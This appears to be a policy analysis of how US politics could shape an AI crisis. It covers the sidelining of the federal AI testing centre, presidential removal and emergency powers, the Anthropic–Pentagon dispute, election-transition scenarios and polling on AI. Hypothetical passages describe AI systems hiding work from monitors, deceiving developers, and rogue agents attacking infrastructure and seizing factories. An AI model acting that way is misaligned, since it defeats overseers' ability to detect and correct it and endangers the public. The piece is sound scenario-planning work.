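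Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to the November article that ABC News carried. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

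The centre can evidently still publish testing methods and findings about Chinese systems, but the public has lost the government's judgment of the leading American models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the press reported the halt. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark with the centre in October. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

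### The Supreme Court and independent regulators

Unlike Burns, the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had legal protection against dismissal. A 1914 law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. ABA Journal describes this as part of a broader campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

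A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement after the 2025 dismissal, citing a 1935 Supreme Court decision. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The justices held that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be free to remove its members even where the statute forbids it.

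The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception because of a separate ruling the same day. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only bodies that set monetary policy should be exempt from the rule, and predicted chaos over the questions it leaves open.

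Under the ruling, Congress can give an American AI regulator more power only by giving it less independence from the president. If Congress let a regulator block dangerous models, the president could fire its leaders at will. A body that only tested models and published the results might keep some protection from removal, because the Court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power. Congress could also try to protect a regulator's independence by requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. But the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all, which would be a serious problem if a dangerous model were about to be released.

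### Are elected governments entitled to redirect agencies?

The Court's reasoning is also the best defence of what the administration has done. Voters choose a president, and they can hold the president responsible for the government only if its officials follow the president's policies. An official whom nobody can remove does not have to answer to anyone voters elected, and may defer to the members of Congress who control the budget. AI policy involves real choices about growth, risk and rivalry with China, and technical experts have no special right to make them. The Biden administration made such choices when it founded the institute. Trump campaigned on reversing Biden's AI policy, so voters had some warning.

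According to ABC News, some people also think a closer link with the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a report on how well a model finds software flaws could help attackers.

This argument justifies appointing new leaders, dropping a line of research, moving the centre to another department, or openly closing it. But it doesn't justify hiding unwelcome findings from the public, because voters can't hold a president responsible for a danger they have never heard of. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, made a similar case. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepted the National Security Agency's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Where secrecy is necessary, officials could still show the full results to congressional committees.

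### Signs of a purge

A scenario author can turn this dispute into a variable by tracking a few signs that outsiders can observe. No single sign is proof, because each also has an innocent explanation.

| Indicator | The US testing centre in 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removals without a stated fault | A director removed after four days | New governments choose their own people |
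| Vacancies | No permanent head since Fall resigned | Slow recruitment |
| Budget | About $15 million, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's | Congress sets most of it |
| Publication of test results | Stopped in June, with at least one later exception | Secrecy about cyber capabilities |
| Release of unwelcome findings | The exception concerned a Chinese model | Chinese models are part of its job |

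The last indicator deserves the most weight, because a government can fill every post, raise the budget and still suppress the most important report. A bigger budget would be a bad sign if the results went only to the president, since it would add capacity without accountability. The centre's funding may well grow. One bill would raise it to $20 million, and a more ambitious draft would authorize $100 million, according to Transformer. A change of name is little evidence either way, since Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in 2025 and went on publishing.

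A scenario can combine these indicators in a simple chain of probabilities. Let d be the chance that testers detect a dangerous capability, u the chance that their warning then reaches senior officials unaltered, and p the chance that the public then hears of it. Officials learn of the danger with probability d × u, and the public with probability d × u × p. In a healthy system, d might be 0.8, u 0.9 and p 0.8, which gives officials a 72% chance of knowing and the public about a 58% chance. Suppose a purge drives out some of the best testers, makes the rest more cautious about reporting bad news, and ends most publication, lowering d, u and p to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Officials would then have a 48% chance of knowing and the public about a 5% chance.

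The figures are made up, but the purge damages accountability far more than it damages capacity. The fall from 72% to 48% also hurts the president, because a leader who fires the people who bring bad news faces a version of the dictator's dilemma and may use new powers over AI companies to stop the wrong model.

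## How do emergency powers enter AI crisis scenarios?

Congress has already passed laws that a US president could use to control an AI company quickly, without a regulator. Some let the executive command or restrict private companies in a crisis, and another lets it send soldiers into cities. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* finds explicit emergency provisions in about 90% of the world's constitutions. The US Constitution has no general emergency provision, so a president's emergency powers come mostly from statutes, and their extent depends on how judges interpret those statutes.

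### Four laws

| Law | Trigger | What it allows | Who can end its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges an order necessary for national defence | Putting federal contracts ahead of other customers; funding production | The president; Congress, by changing the act or letting it lapse |
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which the act does not define | Powers in more than 100 other laws | The president, including by not renewing it each year; Congress, subject to a veto |
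| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Blocking transactions and freezing property in which foreigners have an interest | As for any declared emergency |
| Insurrection Act (1807) | A state asks for help, or the president judges that unrest prevents enforcement of the law | Using soldiers as police | The president; Congress only by passing a new law |

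The Defense Production Act matters most to AI companies because a president can use it without declaring an emergency. Under its first title, a president could order a cloud company to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To divert supplies from the civilian market, the president must also find that they are scarce and essential to defence. The act no longer lets a president requisition property such as a data centre. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills.

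*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government merge AI development into one project under its direct control, much as the president does in *AI 2027*. That would greatly stretch a law about priority contracts, but presidents of both parties have stretched it before. In a 2023 order, Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, and the Mercatus Center argues that he had no authority for parts of the order. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, yet the Trump administration was still announcing money under it in October. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline, which officials announced two weeks before the midterms alongside a Republican congressman in a toss-up race.

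A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The president alone decides when to declare a national emergency, so the bill might mainly lead to more declarations.

When Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in December 2026, his words had no legal effect, but a presidential proclamation to that effect would have made emergency powers available under a long list of statutes. A president can easily declare an emergency, and it is very hard to end one against the president's wishes. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds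 needed to override him.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would let a president stop American companies from selling AI services to foreign customers, or freeze a foreign developer's assets. Using it against an American company's business at home would be much harder, though a president might use the company's foreign investors as a pretext. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in February 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026) recounts that Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs. The justices held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. An AI company could similarly argue that a power to regulate its transactions does not include a power to run it.

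The tariff case also shows how little a company might gain from winning. By the time of the ruling, the government had already collected over $130 billion, and it imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of it, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, and a similar delay in a case about an AI milestone could mean that the court rules after the milestone has passed.

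The Insurrection Act concerns the public more than the companies. A president could use it to send troops against rioters at data centres, or against protesters the president chose to call rioters. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago under a different statute, reasoning that it probably applies only where the president already has authority to enforce the law with the regular military. The Insurrection Act is the main source of that authority, so the ruling may make presidents more likely to invoke this stronger statute.

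### Pressure without a declaration

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government used procurement law for its hardest push so far against an American AI company. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to give up the company's red lines on surveillance and weapons. According to the statement, officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the label would imply that Claude endangers national security and using the act would imply that Claude is essential to it.

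The government chose the label, which left open whether the Defense Production Act can make a company retrain a model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, reads it as covering only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

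The courts have split. The California court called the government's record "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

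The Pentagon is entitled to buy its software elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and the California ruling does not require it to return. The ban on unrelated business is more worrying, because a president could use a similar ban to ruin a company for refusing to help with something illegal.

A government can also put pressure on a company through an informal request. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.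 Secrecy is easy to defend in this case, but an informal request has no expiry date, and Congress may never hear of it. A scenario that dates government control from a formal declaration could miss the point at which that control began.

### The case for speed, and how officials rehearse it

An AI attack might unfold faster than a legislature can act. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in emergencies because they know less and take longer to act. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) partly support this argument in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which found that international negotiations moved too slowly and that governments depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing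 an AI Action Plan* recommends emergency powers even without an attack, to build power and computing infrastructure faster.

RAND has rehearsed AI crises with officials in its Day After AGI exercises, two-hour games in which players typically act as the president's senior national security advisers. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations on its page.

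*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis game run four times with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are now taking over factories. Every group wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. They asked for ways to switch off particular systems and for quick help from AI companies. Some players suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

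Abuse of power at home is not among the seven key issues that Smith and colleagues report. Civil rights came up in two of the four runs, when players discussed fitting shutdown switches to private products. Players were instructed to assume that national politics would be much as it was at the time, so the exercise held the regime fixed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs about an AI-designed virus, held with 119 participants, and its main issues do not include domestic abuse of power either. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which concerns a race to AGI, players who thought the winner would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action. The paper notes that such action would require "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes.

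The players may have worried about abuse without saying so, and people with two hours to stop an attack will concentrate on the attack. But everyone in the robot scenario played a member of the executive, so nobody represented Congress, a court or a state governor. RAND could easily test whether players would raise the concern by adding a third turn, set six months later, in which the attacks have stopped and the president wants to keep the new powers.

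### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a 5% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, its chance under a state of emergency would be about 8%, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion that year.

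It is unclear how much of the 59% increase the emergencies caused. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy directly, and leaders who already want more power have more reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. An author who adds the full 59% to a scenario assumes that the emergencies caused the whole increase.

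The figure is also hard to apply to the United States, where many declared emergencies do little more than keep sanctions on foreign targets in place. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney still saw a real risk to democracy from Trump's border emergency, though they considered American democracy much more robust than Turkey's. An emergency that put soldiers or AI systems under new command would resemble the foreign cases more closely.

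Hungary is a useful model for scenarios in which emergency powers become permanent. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how parliament let Orbán rule by decree indefinitely in March 2020 because of Covid-19. The government gave up that mandate within months, but it continued to govern by decree under further emergencies, including one declared in 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

### From an incident to expiry or permanence

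Suppose that in April 2029 AI agents disable power and water controls in several American cities, killing dozens of people, and nobody knows who released them. On the third day the president declares a national emergency and invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), because some of the agents' traffic came through foreign servers. If investigators later trace the agents to an American company, the case for using IEEPA weakens, but the emergency declaration remains in effect until someone ends it.

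In the second week, the president uses the Defense Production Act to put government work first at the largest data centres. If that work fills 60% of their capacity, all other customers have to share the rest, including rival AI developers and the outside researchers who might check the government's account. The leading company also agrees to give the government its newest model and delay the public release. Each step is a reasonable response to a deadly attack, and a president with no intention of seizing power might take all of them.

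By July the attacks have stopped. In one continuation, the priority orders run out after 90 days, members of both parties see the evidence that the agents are gone, and the company releases its model. In the other, the White House says that dormant agents may still be hiding in the networks. Nobody outside the project can disprove this, because only the project has the computing power and data to check. The president renews the emergency in April 2030. Congress votes to end it but can't override the veto. By then the project's AI systems defend the power grid, so even the president's opponents hesitate to switch them off.

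The two scenarios begin with the same incident, declaration and orders, but differ in who can check that the danger has passed. Everyone can see when a hurricane is over, but the only people able to tell that an AI threat has ended may be those whose powers depend on it continuing.

### Telling a temporary measure from a power grab

The most useful reform would make emergencies expire unless Congress approved them. At present, if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency going by sustaining a veto. Under the reform, the president would need a majority in both houses. The ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced several times since 2019, would set the deadline for approval at 30 days. One of the laws that remained after the tariff ruling already works in a similar way, allowing temporary tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them.

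Sunset clauses can become a formality. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the Defense Production Act since 1950, with only two lapses in the past 40 years. Renewal would be a stronger check if the law required new evidence that the threat continued. A sunset clause for AI emergency powers would also have to cover more than legal authority, because the government could still have a copy of the model on its servers after the emergency ends. The original order should specify when the government must return computing power to its owners and what happens to the model and anything built from it.

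Congress needs access during the emergency, while members can still influence the response. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders from both parties. A similar arrangement for AI emergencies would have to include technical staff, because eight politicians could not judge from a briefing whether dormant agents were still in the grid. The group would also need the logs of what officials had asked the models to do. A president who used the systems only for defence would lose little by sharing those logs.

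Congress can also require the government to give notice and use the least drastic remedy. In the Anthropic case, the judge who granted the first injunction found that the company had received no chance to respond and that the Pentagon had not considered less intrusive measures (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). These duties slow an honest government slightly, and if a government breaks them, a court has a definite violation to rule on. The shutdown tools that RAND's players wanted would also help, because a government that can switch off one infected system has a weaker excuse for taking control of all of them.

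## What if a contested election coincides with an AI milestone?

A US president who loses an election in November keeps every emergency power until noon on 20 January. During those eleven weeks, officials don't know whom they will report to next, and if the result is disputed, two people claim the presidency. If an AI milestone arrived in this period, the government might have days to decide whether a company may keep running a system that deceives its developers, while half the country believes the person deciding has just lost or stolen the election. The American Interest's *Getting from November to January* (2020), by an organizer of an exercise on the 2020 election, argued that planners had concentrated on protecting the vote and neglected the weeks after it.

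### How far AI could move during a transition

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028 and the inauguration is 74 days, or 2.43 months, later. Over that period the trend would multiply the horizon by:

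2^(2.43 / 3.6) ≈ 1.6

Over the 26 months from November 2026 to January 2029, it would multiply it by:

2^(26 / 3.6) ≈ 150

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If this trend continued, they would reach about 2,500 hours (fifteen months of full-time work) by election day and about 4,000 hours (two years) by the inauguration. These figures are extrapolations and should not be read as a forecast.

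The short calculation is much more reliable than the long one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change hardly affects the 1.6, but it could move the 150 to anywhere from about 95 to 260. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

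The trend also comes from tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's reports about their own work, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. An author can use the trend to judge how much might change during a transition, but it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do on inauguration day.

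### The two calendars

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

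| Date | US politics | AI forecasts and trends |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Democrats take control of Congress | Lifland and colleagues' fastest model has the superhuman researcher in February |
| Second half of 2027 | Candidates seek their parties' nominations | Most of their simpler extrapolations have it here |
| Mid-2028 | The parties choose nominees | Their slowest extrapolation has it here |
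| 7 November 2028 | Election | METR's trend reaches about 94 times its November 2026 level |
| 13 December to 6 January | States certify results, electors vote, Congress counts the votes | The trend continues |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration | The trend reaches about 150 times |

These dates could easily move. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate.

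If a single milestone were equally likely to arrive on any day between late November 2026 and the inauguration, it would have about a 9% chance of arriving during the transition. The election result would also have to be in dispute, so the two are unlikely to coincide. They are more likely to coincide if rapid progress produces several dangerous systems, or if an earlier milestone has already made the campaign bitter.

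### What happened when people rehearsed a disputed election

In June 2020 the Transition Integrity Project, founded by the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman, ran four games about the coming election. *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes the method. The 67 players included former officials and campaigners from both parties. Seven teams represented the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. A team could attempt any move. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and umpires and dice rolls decided the result.

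| Starting point | How the game ended |
|---|---|
| Unclear result | Two people claimed to be commander-in-chief on 20 January |
| Clear Biden win | Trump's team gave up contesting the result and turned to pardons and business deals |
| Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote | Biden's team withdrew its concession, and again two people claimed command |
| Narrow Biden win | Four Republican senators broke ranks, and an uneasy handover followed |

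In several games, Trump's team refused to give the incoming administration security clearances or briefings. This may be the most important finding for an AI crisis, because a new president could inherit a dangerous system without knowing about it.

The conservative group Judicial Watch attacked the project in *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020). The project did treat Trump as the main threat and aimed most of its advice at restraining him. But its players also depicted Democrats taking extreme steps. In the third game, Biden's team encouraged western states to threaten secession. The organizers themselves made a better criticism, that the games barely covered litigation, had too few players from state government and may have rewarded partisan moves.

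Trump did contest his defeat, but the courts and the states held up better than they had in the games. He and his allies lost nearly all of their more than 60 lawsuits. His supporters in seven states signed unofficial certificates as electors, but no governor or legislature endorsed a rival slate, and Vice President Pence refused to reject the official ones. The news report *Trump allies at Heritage declare 2024 election illegitimate in advance* points out that the project warned of violence but did not imagine the Capitol riot. The briefing problem also occurred, as the administration did not formally release transition resources until 23 November and Biden received his first daily intelligence briefing a week later.

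Two days after the January 6 riot, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, what could prevent an unstable president from launching nuclear weapons. Milley could at least point to an established launch procedure, but a general asked the same question about a powerful AI system might have none to cite.

Congress closed some of these gaps in 2022. The vice president now has no power to reject electoral votes, and an objection needs support from a fifth of each house. If no candidate concedes within five days, more than one can receive transition support. No serious dispute has yet tested the new law.

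Brooks also helped to lead the Democracy Futures Project, which ran five games with nearly 200 players in May and June 2024. The games explored a second Trump term rather than a contested election, and The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* explains that play began just after he had been sworn in. In the games, lawsuits did little to restrain the president, the opposition failed to coordinate, and players on Trump's side used deepfakes to portray peaceful protests as riots. According to The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, a plan to detain millions of migrants failed because of its cost, and Republican governors joined Democrats in resisting federal control of their National Guard troops.

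Trump won in 2024, Kamala Harris conceded, and the handover was peaceful. The pressure on universities, broadcasters and critics that followed matched the games. The courts have constrained Trump more than they did in the games, stopping a Guard deployment in Chicago and striking down many tariffs. Funding and governors have constrained him less, as Congress provided $45 billion for immigration detention in July 2025 and Texas sent its own Guard troops to Illinois that October.

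Other exercises came closer to this scenario. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Democracy on the Front Lines* (2024) covers a contested count in Lancaster County and unrest on Inauguration Day. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) draws on five exercises about AI threats to election offices. A forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, proposes adapting the Democracy Futures format to advanced AI. RAND already runs games about AI crises, so the simplest improvement would be to set one in December 2028 with a team for each candidate.

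### Has AI-generated content changed an election result?

There is no good evidence that AI-generated content has changed the result of an election. The most cited case is Slovakia, where a fake recording in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss election fraud spread days before the 2023 vote. His party lost to Robert Fico's by about five points, but Fico's party had led most polls beforehand. In January 2024, a robocall with a copy of Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, but Biden won it easily. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found only 27 viral pieces of AI content in the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no sign that they had affected the results.

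Experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots may sway voters more than fake content does. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and outside a study most voters can choose not to.

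This evidence is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. In 2020 Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 43,000 votes. If about 21,500 voters in those states, fewer than one in 500, had switched from Biden to Trump, the Electoral College would have tied. No existing study could detect an effect that small in a real election. The AI used in the 2023 and 2024 elections was also much weaker than what voters will encounter in 2028.

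AI can also prolong a dispute by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss real evidence. In experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. This worked against written reports but not video. Evidence that an AI system is misbehaving would consist mostly of logs and memos, so it would be easy to dismiss.

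### A warning before the vote

Suppose that on 1 November 2028 a company's testers discover that its newest system, which automates AI research, has been hiding work from its monitors. The company tells the White House. If the incident counts as critical under state law, the company must tell New York within 72 hours, by 4 November, which is three days before the vote. It could wait until 16 November, nine days after the vote, to tell California. The president decides what goes into the nominees' intelligence briefings, so the opposition candidate might learn of the problem from a leak.

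The president has full legal authority to act, but the company can act faster and with less political risk by switching the system off. The company might prefer to wait a week, though, because a shutdown would set it back against its competitors.

Any public warning would look like a campaign tactic. On 28 October 2016 the FBI director, James Comey, told Congress that the bureau was examining more of Hillary Clinton's emails, and many of her supporters still blame him for her defeat. If he had kept quiet and the news had come out later, her opponents would have called it a cover-up. An outside evaluator might be more credible than a president, but only if it could show its evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company and its evaluators could agree before the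 campaign what they would publish after a serious incident, so that they wouldn't have to decide in the last week before the vote.

### A warning during the dispute

If the testers make the discovery on 20 November, with two candidates claiming victory, the warning still goes to the sitting president. The 2022 law can give both transition teams offices and money, but it does not require the president to show them a classified AI project. Their staff would also need security clearances. In 2024 Trump's team did not sign the agreement for FBI background checks until December. The company might therefore have to decide whether to brief one candidate, both or neither, and each choice could look like taking sides.

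The outgoing president could order the system shut down or use emergency statutes to redirect the company's computing power. A shutdown would be easier to trust, because it would deny the system to both sides. If the president took control of the system instead, opponents would reasonably ask whether it would be used to reverse the election. By a rough estimate from METR's trend, the time horizon of a foreign rival's AI systems would grow to about 1.6 times its original length if the rival kept working through a 74-day freeze. That would be a real loss for a leading country, but probably one it could withstand.

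In the worst case, two people would claim command at noon on 20 January, as they did at the end of two of the 2020 games. Military officers could wait for Congress or the courts. In the game that began with a narrow Biden win, the military made clear that it was ready to support him once the Senate had voted. An AI system trained to obey the president would need a rule for deciding who the president was, and the engineers who wrote it would in effect be judging who had won the election. A safer default would be for such systems to do only routine defensive work until Congress had finished counting the votes.

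### A warning after the inauguration

By February 2029 one president has undisputed legal authority, but the administration is half empty. A new president has about 4,000 posts to fill, and more than 1,000 of them need Senate approval. The warning might reach an acting official who has never heard of the project, after the people who ran it have left. If the previous administration withheld briefings, the new one would have to rely on the company's account of its own system.

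John F. Kennedy had a similar problem in 1961, when he inherited a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. He let it go ahead less than three months after taking office, relying heavily on the people who had designed it, and the invasion failed within days. A president who inherited an AI project would be in an even weaker position if the only people able to evaluate the system worked for the company that built it.

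A new president can admit that the system is dangerous without admitting a mistake, because someone else approved it, and that makes the warning easier to believe. It would be less convincing to people who thought the election had been stolen. In polls after 2020, most Republicans said that Biden had not won legitimately, and in 2029 the losing side might see an AI emergency as an excuse to seize more power.

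Part of the remedy has existed since 2004, when nominees became able to request security clearances for transition staff before the election. Each nominee could include a few AI specialists among those staff, and the government could brief both groups together from the summer of 2028. The winner would then have someone who already understood the system, and the loser's specialists could confirm that the danger was real.

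## Could anti-AI backlash realign politics?

A disputed election would be even harder to settle if the campaign had been about AI. In a September poll by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Public unease alone would not amount to a realignment, which is a lasting change in which groups of voters support which party.

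### What the polls asked

Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five random-sample surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in every one. The wording still affects the size of the gap. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and 37% chose it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* asked about harm and benefit more directly.

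| Survey, 2026 | Subject of the question | Worried answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June, in Roser | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% negative | 17% positive |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Effect on their own daily lives | 53% more harm | 34% more good |
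| AP-NORC, September, in Labow | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |

Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The combined 73% made headlines, but people can be somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" happen without expecting it to. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own.

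The gap between the parties is wider when the question is stronger. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Some of this gap may be a reaction to who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

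Attitudes differ more between regions of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, despite high worry in the West. A backlash is therefore more likely to slow AI in the United States and Europe than in Asia.

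### From disliking AI to voting on it

Dislike of AI affects an election only if voters care about AI more than other issues, see a difference between the candidates on it, and vote differently as a result. Few voters see much difference so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Of 100 voters, about 64 think AI is developing too fast. If one in ten of those ranks AI above every other issue, about 6 remain. If 44% of them trust one party more, as in the poll, that leaves about 3. If four-fifths of those already vote for the party they trust, AI changes the vote of fewer than one person in a hundred. The one-in-ten and four-fifths figures are invented to show how a large majority can have a small electoral effect. The effect would grow quickly if one party became known for limiting AI and the other for resisting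 limits. The surge of public concern in *AI 2027* had not appeared by mid-2026 in the survey its authors chose.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

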